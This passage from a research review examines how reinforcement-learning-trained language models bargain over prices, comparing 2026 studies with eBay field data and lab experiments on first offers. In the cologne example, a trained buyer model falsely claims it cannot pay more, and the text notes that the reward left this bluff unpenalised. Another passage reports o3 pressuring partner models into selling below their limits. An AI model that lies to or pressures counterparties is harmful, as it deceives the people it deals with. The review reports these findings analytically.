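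Training on a reward for fairness did not produce even deals in a new setting. Shea and Yu suggest that the mismatch between the tasks may be the cause, because CraigslistBargain states no limits for either side and they had to infer them. The results don't show hard bargaining either, since the average price was well within what the buyer could pay and the published table has no agreement rate for the offline seller.

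### Adding new conversations after each round

A seller trained purely offline gets no data on how buyers react to its own bargaining. Jiang and colleagues, whose reward for sellers was described earlier, use a compromise they call batch-online training. They deploy the current seller, record a batch of its conversations, train on that batch and deploy the updated seller. Their method, IterPO, fits a value function to the outcomes of those conversations. It then trains the language model to write replies that the value function scores highly, without generating the rest of each conversation.

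In their CraigslistBargain experiment, both sides were copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, and only the seller learned. Training ran for four rounds of 400 conversations each, and the agreement rate rose from 82.5 per cent before training to 97.8 per cent in the last round. The seller had much the same incentive as CHAI's price-only seller but did the opposite.

New conversations probably help, because if the seller concedes too little, the next batch contains the sales it lost, and the value function can learn from them. But the two experiments also differ in that the Qwen seller started with a high agreement rate and faced another Qwen model instead of a rule-based buyer.

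IterPO also discounts the reward by a factor of 0.9 for each turn. A guaranteed sale at the full listing price next turn is worth 0.9 now, so the seller should immediately accept any offer above 90 per cent of the listing price. CHAI's price-only reward had no comparable penalty for delay. A simpler baseline that uses only the current turn's reward scored 0.54 on new listings, almost the same as IterPO's 0.55. The untrained model scored 0.36. Most of the improvement on this task seems to come from learning to close quickly, and planning several turns ahead added little.

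Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify the seller's behaviour in 300 matched pairs of conversations. From the untrained seller to the one from the last round of training, concessions fell from 1.69 to 1.15 per conversation, and the share of conversations in which the seller split the difference fell from 31 to 9 per cent. These declines don't establish that the seller bargained harder, because the number of bargaining rounds also fell, from 2.23 to 1.00, and the trained seller made more concessions per round. Its reward before discounting rose too, but failed sales count as zero, so some of the increase comes from closing more deals and not from higher prices.

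The same experiment included ArCHer, a method that learns a value function from stored conversations and then favours replies that did better than expected. Its offline variant scored 0.45 on new listings, better than the untrained model but well below IterPO. It also received new batches, so the experiment did not test learning from human records alone. All the buyers were language models, and nobody has shown that the 97.8 per cent figure would hold with human buyers.

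### Where later offline methods went

Researchers have since developed other ways to avoid overrating replies that nobody tried, but they have mostly tested them on tasks other than negotiation. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two popular ones. The Monte Carlo method trains the value function to predict the reward that followed each recorded reply, so it never takes a maximum over replies outside the record. Implicit Language Q-Learning estimates the value of a situation from the better replies in the record, which also avoids scoring new replies during training.

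*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced implicit language Q-learning and compared it with CHAI on dialogue about images. In *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of test tasks for language models, a Monte Carlo seller bargains with a simulated buyer in a car showroom. Neither comparison shows how these methods would handle the failed sales in CraigslistBargain.

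Recent work on CraigslistBargain has largely returned to simulated partners. After the first stage of training, He, Liao and colleagues used only the dataset's listings, as starting points for simulated negotiations. *UP-NRPA* skips offline training and searches for a strategy during each test conversation. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) trains its buyer against a simulated seller, using 200 starting situations.

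These newer studies also score deals differently. In the cognitive-state study, the buyer's return rises from 0 at the seller's price to a maximum of 1 at the buyer's target, so the buyer gains nothing by pushing the price below its target. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), which trains its agent by adversarial self-play, counts a negotiation as a success if it closes within eight turns and the buyer's normalised utility is at least 0. The utility threshold is met at any price no worse for the buyer than the seller's reference price. A buyer that pays the reference price can therefore count as a success, as can one that haggles well, so a high success rate would be weak evidence of hard bargaining.

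## Reinforcement learning on large language models that bargain over prices

The planners for CraigslistBargain are small models trained to steer a fixed language model. Three studies from 2026 trained the large language model itself, so training could change its prices, its wording and its willingness to quit. Their results conflict. One buyer learned to open with very low offers and still reached agreement in 92 per cent of its negotiations. In another study, agents learned to hold out by imitating another model, but went back to easy deals after reinforcement learning.

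All three studies take some or all of their products from a set of 930 Amazon listings with price histories. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost, and scores are based on share of the surplus. None of the studies uses the CraigslistBargain dialogues or scoring, but Bergemann and colleagues also used its 1,402 listings, with new budgets and costs drawn at random. For the television listed at $275, their rules put the seller's cost between $82.50 and $123.75 and the buyer's budget between $55 and $288.75. In all three studies, every bargaining partner is another language model.

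### A buyer that went too far and recovered

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 30 billion parameters that Alibaba released in July 2025. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. With *B* for the buyer's budget, *C* for the seller's cost and *P* for the final price, the reward for a deal is

reward = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

The buyer's reward is 1 if it buys at the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its whole budget or reaches no deal. The reward is −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format. For some products the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so any deal has a negative reward and the buyer should leave without one.

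Each side could send up to six messages. A program blocked any deal below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes. In each of 60 iterations, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each, for a total of 30,720 negotiations. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, is a form of policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the eight attempts at the same product. If two attempts each earn 0.8 and the other six fail and earn 0, the baseline is 0.2. If all eight fail, they all earn the same reward, so the buyer learns nothing from that product.

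Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases. Before training, the buyer usually opened with an offer close to its budget. Over the first 12 iterations, its opening offers fell sharply and its deals improved. Between iterations 12 and 20, it opened so low that negotiations often deadlocked, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations earned zero, which cancelled out the gains from a few excellent deals. Between iterations 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the agreement rate recovered. After iteration 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals.

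The deadlock phase closely resembles the hard bargaining of the 2018 agents, except that this buyer got out of it. A likely reason is that the seller it trained against, unlike their partners, refused some deals. The seller could not sell below its cost and was free to quit. Extreme demands therefore earned 0 often enough for the buyer to learn from them, and the method could compare those failures directly with more moderate attempts at the same product. The buyer needed no penalty for failed deals, whereas CHAI needed a large one to reach 90 per cent agreement.

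Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion because conversations grew longer while the buyer became more aggressive again. Their appendix makes this less convincing. When a deal was possible, conversations were longest around iteration 20 and later settled at a shorter length, while those with no possible deal stayed long. The group also ran no test that kept the buyer's prices and removed its arguments, so the buyer may have learned which prices this seller would accept. They report no repeated training runs, and another run might not go through the same phases.

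#### A $70 bottle of cologne

Liu and colleagues publish two conversations about the same product, a cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so there is $32.76 to divide.

The untrained buyer opened at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56 and mentioned that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer's reward was 0.

The trained buyer opened at $10, less than half the seller's cost, and said it was on a tight budget. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30 as its best and final price. The seller accepted, and the reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79.

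The buyer opened with an extreme offer but then tripled it, so it was anchoring and then making large concessions rather than bargaining hard in the full sense. The seller also made the buyer's task easier by naming $30 in its first reply. The buyer falsely claimed that it could go no higher when it had another $26 to spend, and nothing in the reward discouraged this bluff.

Turning down $35 was still a gamble. A deal at $35 was worth 0.64 to the buyer, and one at $30 was worth 0.79. If the seller would either accept $30 or quit, insisting on $30 made sense only if the chance of acceptance was above 81 per cent.

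### The same buyer against firmer sellers

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 products not seen in training, first with the familiar Qwen seller and then with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, as the seller. For comparison, they also tested GPT-5.4 as the buyer. The GPT-5.4 rows below are for its high-reasoning setting.

| Seller | Buyer | Agreement rate | Surplus share per deal | Average reward |
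|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Untrained Qwen | 73% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Qwen | Trained Qwen | 92% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Untrained Qwen | 61% | 0.06 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained Qwen | 75% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The surplus shares against the GPT-5.4 seller are recalculated here because the published ones don't fit their definition. Liu and colleagues define surplus share as an average over completed deals. Yet they report 0.4081 for both the trained buyer's surplus share and its average reward, although a quarter of its negotiations failed and earned nothing. Both numbers can be right only if the surplus share also counts failures as 0. The other buyers' figures support this, since in nearly every case the reward is close to the published share minus the rate at which the buyer exceeded its budget. Dividing the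 published shares by the agreement rate gives the average share per completed deal.

With this correction, the results show a sharper trade-off than the published table does. The trained buyer got more than twice as much from each deal as the GPT-5.4 buyer did, but it failed to reach a deal almost three times as often. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in deal rates (75 against 91 per cent), which is about five times its standard error.

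The trained buyer was right to bargain this way, judged by its own reward. It would do worse than the GPT-5.4 buyer only if the penalty for each failed negotiation were more than about 1.4 times the whole surplus. Most of the loss fell on the seller. If a deal was possible in nearly every negotiation, the seller averaged about 0.34 of the surplus against the trained buyer and about 0.73 against the GPT-5.4 buyer. Together, the two sides lost about 0.16 of the surplus to the extra failures.

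The effect on fairness depends on the seller. With the Qwen seller, the trained buyer took 84 per cent of the surplus. With the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer's average deal was close to an even split, whereas the GPT-5.4 buyer left the seller about 80 per cent. A more demanding buyer can therefore bring deals closer to an even split when the usual outcome favours the seller.

Liu and colleagues also gave the Qwen seller three hostile personalities, including one instructed to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer still reached agreement with this seller 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the GPT-5.4 buyer and less than 1 per cent for the untrained one. In these deals the trained buyer got about a third of the surplus on average, using the same correction. It got 84 per cent from the ordinary seller, so unlike the 2018 agents, it was not holding out for one fixed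 price.

The trained buyer took about 91 per cent of the surplus from each deal with a seller that begged for a better price, more than it took from the ordinary seller. It also reached a deal less often, in 77 per cent of negotiations with the begging seller compared with 92 per cent with the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues present this test as a measure of resistance to emotional manipulation. But the GPT-5.4 buyer reached a deal with the begging seller in 89 per cent of negotiations, so the trained buyer lost deals that a less aggressive buyer could have made.

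### Opening high and then conceding

In the cologne example, a very low opening offer did not stop the two sides from agreeing. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a tournament among models they had not trained. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 products, making 15,000 negotiations in total. A deal was possible for 400 of the products.

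An offer in this system is a formal command, separate from the chat, so it is clear whether a price in a message is binding. The table shows how each model did as a seller when a deal was possible. The concession column shows how much the seller gave up each round, as an average share of the gap between its current offer and its cost. It counts only negotiations that ended in a valid deal.

| Seller | First offer divided by cost | Conceded per round | Agreement rate | Surplus share per deal |
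|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.04 | 55% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.06 | 43% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.07 | 52% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2.14 | 54% | 94.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 1.97 | 50% | 92.1% | 49.6% |

OpenAI's o3 opened far higher than the others, conceded fastest and had the highest surplus share. It also had the highest agreement rate, though its lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much. For the television listed at $275, the seller's limit would average about $103, so an opening at 3.04 times the limit would be about $314, which is more than the listing price.

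The fast concessions are partly a result of the high opening. A seller with a cost of $100 who drops to $200 has given up half the gap between opening price and cost if the opening was $304, but only 6 per cent of it if the opening was $206. Still, o3 clearly made concessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to refusing to move, with the slowest concessions and the lowest agreement rate of the five sellers, but it still captured more of the surplus than the three more accommodating models.

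As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model and again had the largest share of the surplus (47.2 per cent) and the highest agreement rate (98.0 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share (24.3 per cent) and the lowest agreement rate (86.4 per cent), even though it conceded the fastest, at 67 per cent of its remaining gap per round.

These are correlations among five models that differ in many other ways. All five received instructions that recommended aggressive opening offers, gradual concessions and a readiness to leave, so the tournament can't show what the models would do without them. But it shows that a bargainer can open with an extreme offer and still lose few deals if it then makes concessions. Two copies of o3 agreed 99 per cent of the time, whereas two copies of the standard selfish agent that Chawla and colleagues trained rarely did.

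When no good deal existed, pressure from o3 led its partners to sell below their own limit 5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5 per cent of the time. A high agreement rate can therefore include deals that one side should have refused.

### Reinforcement learning that made agents less demanding

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 (2025). They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 (2025) had held with itself. They then used group relative policy optimisation to train them in negotiations against GPT-4.1, randomly assigning them the role of buyer or seller.

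The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. Each cell gives the figure before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the other two, which Bergemann and colleagues do not report for these agents.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share per deal | Surplus share, failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller | 97%, 49%, 99% | 39%, 58%, 40% | 38%, 29%, 40% |
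| 14B buyer | 97%, 72%, 96% | 23%, 45%, 22% | 23%, 32%, 21% |
| 8B seller | 80%, 70%, 78% | 33%, 61%, 32% | 26%, 43%, 25% |
| 8B buyer | 70%, 86%, 70% | 22%, 41%, 20% | 16%, 35%, 14% |

After imitation, the 14B seller took a much larger share of the surplus in each deal but lost half of its possible deals. Reinforcement learning had roughly the same effect on the 2018 agents, but here the change came from copying another model. The published results don't include these agents' opening offers, so it isn't certain that they opened with extreme demands. Reinforcement learning then did the opposite of what it did in 2018, raising the 14B seller's agreement rate from 49.3 to 99.0 per cent and bringing its surplus share back down to about where it had started.

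According to Bergemann and colleagues, imitation taught the agents to wait for good terms, but reinforcement learning then taught them to close. They attribute this change to the reward, which is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal and 0 if there isn't. Since only a deal can earn a reward, they think the agents learned to accept almost any offer.

The explanation fits the 14B seller. Closing more deals raised its average surplus, with failures counted as 0, from 29 to 40 per cent during reinforcement learning. But it doesn't fit the other three agents, whose averages all fell sharply. The 8B buyer's average fell from 35 to 14 per cent, and it also closed fewer deals than before, which a bias towards closing can't explain. The results against o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that the agents had not trained with, follow the same pattern. In six of the eight combinations of model,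 role and opponent, reinforcement learning lowered the surplus that its reward was supposed to raise.

### Why the two studies disagree

The four-phase buyer tests this explanation directly, because its reward is also the surplus share for a deal and 0 for no deal. By the insistence threshold, both rewards give an agent the same reason to hold out. Reinforcement learning raised the buyer's surplus share per deal from 0.24 to 0.84 and its agreement rate from 73 to 92 per cent, so a reward of 0 for no deal can't be enough by itself to make an agent soft.

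**The starting policy** probably matters. The untrained Qwen buyer offered nearly its whole budget, so the easiest way to earn more was to offer less. The 14B seller had learned to hold out and was losing half its deals, so it could most easily gain by closing some of them. On this account, reinforcement learning corrects whatever the agent does worst at the start. That can't explain why the 8B buyer, which did well on both measures after imitation, got worse on both.

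The firmness of the training partner is a weaker explanation. GPT-4.1 may have been a tougher partner than the untrained Qwen seller, but it still conceded a lot to o3 when they bargained over the same 400 products in the tournament. As the buyer, o3 took 55.5 per cent of the surplus and closed 98.3 per cent of the deals. As the seller, it took about 80 per cent and closed 96.8 per cent. The trained Qwen agents ended with 20 to 40 per cent of the surplus against GPT-4.1, well below what o3 had shown was possible.

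**Other parts of the reward** could have pulled the agents away from price. The full reward in the study by Bergemann and colleagues is

reward = 0.5 × (valid messages) + 0.5 × (commands that run) + 0.5 × (consistency) + (surplus share)

Each term in brackets is between 0 and 1, so up to 1.5 of the possible 2.5 points don't depend on price. An agent can collect these points with or without a deal, so in principle they leave the insistence threshold unchanged. The consistency term may still favour short negotiations. It deducts 0.25 points if an agent accepts a worse offer than one it turned down earlier, and another 0.25 if it proposes terms worse than those its opponent has already rejected. An agent that closes at once can't make either mistake. Each mistake loses as many points as giving up a quarter of the surplus, so an agent that isn't good at haggling may do better to stop early. Liu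 and colleagues only penalised violations and gave no points for compliance.

The two studies also score bad deals differently. Liu and colleagues give a buyer −1 for going over its budget, whereas Bergemann and colleagues give an agent that accepts a loss a surplus score of 0, the same as if it had walked away. The lack of a penalty probably explains why reinforcement learning undid one improvement from imitation. When no good deal was possible, the 8B seller accepted a loss against GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of negotiations before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent again after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never did this at any stage, so a larger model may need the penalty less.

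**The amount of training** also differs. The four-phase buyer was trained for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, with no penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues used a learning rate about a tenth as large and penalised changes from the imitation model. They call their experiment a pilot study, and their account of the training ends at step 58. A short run with these settings might well leave an agent only partly trained, but the agent should then still resemble the imitation model.

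After reinforcement learning, the agents were almost exactly where they had been before the imitation stage in agreement, surplus, the 8B seller's losses, and even how results varied with price. Against o3-mini, the 14B buyer's surplus share differed by 21.8 percentage points between the most and least favourable price groups before training, 8.6 after imitation and 22.4 after reinforcement learning. A new reward would be unlikely to reproduce the original model's behaviour in so much detail by chance.

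The training log in the appendix is also hard to reconcile with training that started from the imitation model. Bergemann and colleagues write that in the first 20 steps the agent was learning to produce valid commands and rarely completed a negotiation, and that it broke its price limit more than 30 per cent of the time before improving. But after imitation, the models already closed 41 to 86 per cent of possible deals and broke their limits in at most 1.25 per cent of those negotiations.

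The reinforcement-learning run may have started from the original models by mistake, or the agents may have lost what they had learned from imitation very early in the run. Bergemann and colleagues state that they started from the imitation models, but the published results are not enough to determine what happened. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents softer.

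A useful experiment would keep the model, its starting point and its training partner the same and change one thing at a time, which neither study does. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for accepting a loss, more varied opponents and a schedule that teaches agents to respect their limits before rewarding them for price. These changes seem sensible, but the penalty would mainly prevent bad deals and would not by itself make an agent ask for more when a good deal is available.

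### When the seller has other buyers

In the studies described so far, an agent that fails to reach a deal has no one else to trade with. Real sellers can often turn to another buyer, which changes how much they should concede. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that bargains with three buyers in separate private conversations. In their published example, the seller can send at most three messages to each buyer and seven in total, so it can't send all three messages to every buyer.

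The seller's reward for a deal is (*P* − *C*) / (*L* − *C*), where *L* is the listing price, capped at 1 for prices above *L*. Selling to no one earns 0, and agreeing to a price below cost or breaking another rule earns −1. Walking away from a buyer earns no reward in itself and benefits the seller only because another buyer may offer more.

The insistence threshold extends easily to this case. Suppose a buyer makes an offer worth *s*, and the seller could hold out for a price worth 1 but would lose this buyer if it refused. If the remaining buyers are worth *v* on average, the seller should hold out when the chance that this buyer gives in is greater than

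(*s* − *v*) / (1 − *v*)

This is the earlier formula with a negative penalty. For an offer worth 0.44, the threshold is 44 per cent with no other buyers, but only 20 per cent if the others are worth 0.3. A seller with good alternatives can therefore turn down offers that a seller with one buyer should accept. That seller's agreement rate with each buyer might look poor even though it usually sells the item.

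The example is a baby product listed at $34.99 that costs the seller $18.75. The first buyer can pay up to $17.64, the second $38.37 and the third $25.83, but the seller can't see these limits. All three open at around $10, because a program sets every opening offer at 25 to 30 per cent of the listing price. The trained seller tells the second buyer that it won't accept less than the listing price, and that buyer raises its offer from $10.45 to $18. The seller then makes the same demand of the first buyer. No deal with the first buyer is possible, and the third could give the seller a reward of at most 0.44. Only the second can pay the full price, so the seller gains a lot by identifying that buyer before it concedes anything.

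#### Learning to close before learning to charge

The seller started from the same Qwen model as the four-phase buyer. It bargained against frozen copies of that buyer after training, which could already push for a low price and leave a bad deal. Against these tougher partners, the seller learned behaviors in a different order.

At the start, about a quarter of the model's negotiations ended because it named or accepted a price below its own cost. It eliminated nearly all of these errors in the first 12 steps. From step 12 to step 30 it learned to close deals, and the agreement rate rose from about 46 to 62 per cent, mostly at prices not far above cost. It learned to charge more only after step 30. By step 72, it was keeping about 0.68 of the gap between cost and listing price per deal, and about 97 per cent of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget, up from 56 per cent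 at step 30. The average reward at the end was about 0.55, which implies an agreement rate of roughly 80 per cent.

This seller learned to compromise first and to demand more later, the reverse of the four-phase buyer, which began by demanding too much. The difference may be due to how firm their partners were. A soft seller rewards a lower offer straight away, but a buyer that has learned to hold out gives a new seller few chances to see that a higher price can succeed, and the seller must first learn to make any deals at all. However, Liu and colleagues did not train the same seller against softer buyers, and having three buyers changes the task in other ways.

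This order of learning also offers another possible explanation for the results from Bergemann and colleagues. If their account of the early steps describes the agents they tested, training may have stopped after the agents had learned to close deals but before they had learned to ask for more. Steps in the two studies differ in size, so we can't tell whether 58 steps in one should have been enough.

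The seller's success also shows a weakness in training against fixed partners. The buyers had learned to bargain hard against an untrained seller and were then frozen. Because they no longer adapted, their behaviour was predictable, and a new seller trained against them learned to get high prices from them.

The setup favours a demanding seller because every group of three includes a buyer whose budget is between 100 and 115 per cent of the listing price. Since someone can always afford the full price, the seller has better alternatives than in a market where most buyers expect a discount. Without such a buyer, the same refusal to go below the listing price would leave more items unsold.

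## Evidence from real marketplaces and from human bargaining experiments

The 2026 studies trained their agents against other language models. Hard bargaining may work differently against people, who take offence, have their own habits and can shop elsewhere. The best evidence comes from eBay, where millions of people have haggled with their own money, and from laboratory experiments on first offers.

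### How people haggle on eBay

eBay's Best Offer feature lets a seller post a price and consider lower offers. A buyer can pay the posted price or propose another one, and the two sides then take turns, with at most three offers each. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied more than 25 million of these listings and released the data, which most of the later eBay research uses. Unlike the CraigslistBargain players, these people really do own what they sell and pay for what they buy.

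A third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most of the others ended in disagreement or a delayed deal. Each side conceded gradually and tended to concede when the other did. People also liked to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. Existing bargaining theory explains neither habit, and Backus and colleagues concluded that norms of behaviour matter a great deal to whether bargaining succeeds.

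The halfway habit also appears outside eBay. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found it in seven different settings, including used cars, injury insurance claims, auto-rickshaw rides and a television game show.

Like the Stanford hybrid's pricing rule, this norm rewards a low opening. Suppose a seller lists an item at $100 and both sides always split the difference. A buyer who opens at $70 gets a counter-offer of $85, replies with $77.50 and buys at that price. A buyer who opens at $60 gets a counter-offer of $80, replies with $70 and saves another $7.50. Countering the seller's reply also helps, since the first buyer would have paid $85 by accepting it. These gains depend on the seller continuing to negotiate after the low opening.

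Real haggling also fails often. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen (2025) used the eBay offers to bound how much each side valued each item. A buyer who accepts $40, for instance, must value the item at $40 or more. For the median product, 37 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal even though the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

Pairs of people in the 2018 Stanford experiment failed to reach a deal only 9 per cent of the time. Paid role players with nothing to lose by agreeing are probably more accommodating than real traders, so their failure rate is a hard one for an agent to match. A failed negotiation on eBay may also matter little to the seller, because another buyer can come along. Even so, the price-trained act-level agent failed with people 78 per cent of the time, far worse than either the role players or the eBay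 traders.

### An agent trained on eBay's records

Green and Plunkett (2022), in *The Science of the Deal*, trained reinforcement-learning agents to bargain as buyers or sellers in Best Offer listings. The agents exchange only price offers, without messages. The buyer agent opens with lower offers than human buyers do and bargains longer. Green and Plunkett report that it buys more items than people do and pays less for them, and that the seller agent sells more items at higher prices.

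This result is striking because better prices usually came with fewer deals in the dialogue experiments. Green and Plunkett attribute most of the gain to simple tactics that a person could copy. Their 2023 letter, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes one that the seller agent uses. The agent rejects most first offers, especially generous ones that ask for only a small discount. A buyer who offers $90 for a $100 item has shown that they are willing to pay nearly the full price. The rejection suggests that the price is firm, and buyers often respond by paying it in full.

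Turning down $90 is risky, though, by the same calculation as for the seller with three buyers. Suppose this buyer will either pay $100 or leave, and that if the buyer leaves, the seller can expect $60 from a later buyer or from keeping the item. Rejecting $90 is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting the full price is above 75 per cent. For an offer of $70, the chance would only have to exceed 25 per cent, because the seller has more to gain and less to lose. The tactic therefore makes sense only if generous bidders are much more likely than others to pay the full price, or if the seller has good prospects with other buyers. If the seller can expect $80 elsewhere, any chance above 50 per cent justifies rejecting $90.

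The seller agent therefore bargains harder with buyers who have revealed that they will pay more. According to *The Science of the Deal*, it treats an offer as a sign of both the buyer's willingness to pay and the item's desirability, signs that human sellers ignore. Being firm with some buyers and flexible with others could explain how it sells more often and at higher prices, because an agent that demanded the same price from everyone would lose the buyers who could not pay it.

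### What the agent bargained against

Green and Plunkett wanted a bargaining agent that does well specifically against people. An agent can master chess by playing against itself because chess is a two-player, zero-sum game, so a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent will hold up against anyone. Green and Plunkett point out that bargaining lacks this property. A failed negotiation destroys gains the two sides could have shared, and a policy that exploits one opponent may do badly against another.

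Training the agent on eBay itself was impractical because it would have required listing millions of items or making millions of offers. The researchers instead used the Backus data to train a neural network that imitates people on the site. It predicts when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond, given the listing and earlier offers. The agent then bargained against this network millions of times in a couple of days. The claim that the agent outperforms people is therefore based on bargaining with simulated counterparts, as are most claims about CraigslistBargain agents.

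The simulation has some advantages over the Stanford group's partner. It learned from far more real trades, including many that failed, and eBay's limit of three offers per side stops an agent from repeating its price until the model accepts it. Green and Plunkett also restricted the agent to offers that are common in the data, which avoids CHAI's problem with untried replies, such as an offer of $0. Their buyer's "lower" opening offer is therefore low by the standards of ordinary buyers, but still one that many people make.

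Missing information is harder to deal with, because the records show whether a message came with an offer but not what the message said. If friendly messages win acceptances and rude ones bring rejections, the model will sometimes accept and sometimes reject the same price, for reasons the agent can't observe.

A similar gap in the data could make rejecting generous offers look more effective than it is, although Green and Plunkett do not raise this point. Human sellers may tend to reject a $90 offer when they know the item is scarce, and buyers of scarce items may be more willing to pay the full $100. If the data don't capture the scarcity, the model will attribute the sale to the rejection. An agent that rejected $90 offers for ordinary items would then lose more buyers than its training suggested.

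*An empirical analysis of insistent bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) studied eBay sellers who ask for the same price more than once, and found that this was more common after the buyer made a very lenient or very tough offer. Some human sellers therefore hold firm against generous buyers, so the records the model learned from include some examples of the agent's tactic.

Testing that single tactic live would be much easier than live training. Sellers could decide at random whether to accept or reject each offer above, say, 90 per cent of the posted price. By the usual calculation, they would need about 350 offers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between full-price purchase rates of 30 and 40 per cent.

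### What patience earns

According to Bergemann and colleagues' summary of the eBay findings, more patient buyers obtained lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. But patient buyers may differ from others in many ways, such as having more alternatives.

Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, used random assignment to create differences in patience in a laboratory version of Rubinstein's bargaining game. The rounds followed one another quickly, but each disagreement delayed the eventual payment by a week or a month. The results gave causal evidence that patience improves a player's bargaining position, as Rubinstein's theory predicts.

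Under Rubinstein's formula, a dialogue agent that proposes first gets the whole surplus if it loses nothing by waiting and the person loses even a little. But this result depends on the person having no better option than to keep bargaining, and people in the 2018 experiment mostly declined to deal on the agent's terms.

Patience can also mean answering slowly, which Fong and Waisman (2025) examined with the eBay data in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counter-offer and buyers took 6.1. A seller may be slow because an item is attractive, so comparing slow and fast sellers directly would be misleading. Fong and Waisman therefore predicted each person's delay from that person's behaviour in an earlier negotiation with a different opponent over a different item. They assumed that the delay and the earlier behaviour were connected through unrelated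 circumstances, such as how much time the person was spending online that week.

Doubling a seller's average delay lowered the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points, or 4.4 per cent, and raised the final price by $0.74 relative to the buyer's first offer. No such effects were found when the buyer delayed. The two figures for lost sales imply a starting chance of about 30 per cent. On these averages, the higher price makes up for the lost sales only if selling the item is worth less than about $16 more to the seller than keeping it.

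Delays affected buyers and sellers differently. When sellers took longer to reply, buyers made fewer counter-offers and declined more often. When buyers took longer, sellers also made fewer counter-offers, but their acceptance rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and their refusal rate by 0.86. Fong and Waisman suggest that buyers on eBay may have the stronger position, since many sellers would rather concede than look for another buyer. They cannot establish whether people delay deliberately, but the pattern fits a theory in which a slow reply signals that a bargainer has less to gain from the deal.

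None of this tests the patience that the eBay agent learned. Green and Plunkett's buyer keeps making offers for longer, and Fong and Waisman note that it cannot choose when to send them. A chat agent that repeats its price within a second of every refusal is a different case, because its speed may make its demand seem less firm if people read a quick reply as eagerness.

Fong and Waisman describe another field study of delay, in which Ambrus and colleagues (2018) found that longer delays lowered the final ransom for captives held in Algiers between 1575 and 1692. The records cover only captives whose ransom was eventually agreed, and without data on failed negotiations they cannot show whether holding out also made release less likely.

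### Extreme first offers

Laboratory experiments separate an opening offer's effect on the price from its effect on whether the two sides reach a deal. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three negotiation experiments in which the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome. The first offers strongly predicted the final prices.

The advantage disappeared when the recipient of the offer focused on information that contradicted it. Thinking about the opponent's alternatives to a deal removed it in one experiment, and thinking about the opponent's reservation price removed it in another. An anchor therefore works best on someone who has not worked out the other side's limit, and an agent that relies on one may fare worse with experienced traders.

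On both eBay and CraigslistBargain, the seller's posted price is already an anchor. A buyer's low opening offer competes with that anchor, so the results of experiments on first offers don't apply directly to the buyer agents.

In *Starting high and ending with nothing*, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found in two experiments that extreme first offers offend people and cause them to walk away. An extreme offer can still pull counter-offers and the final price towards it, but the person who made it benefits only if the other side keeps negotiating. The relative power of the negotiators also affected the outcome.

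Suppose the $100 item is worth $90 to the buyer. Opening at $70 led to a price of $77.50 and a gain of $12.50, and opening at $60 led to a price of $70 and a gain of $20. The lower opening is better on average unless it cuts the chance of a deal by more than 37.5 per cent, for instance from 80 to below 50 per cent. A buyer can therefore profit from an opening that offends quite a few sellers. The calculation changes if the buyer really needs the item or expects to deal with the same seller again.

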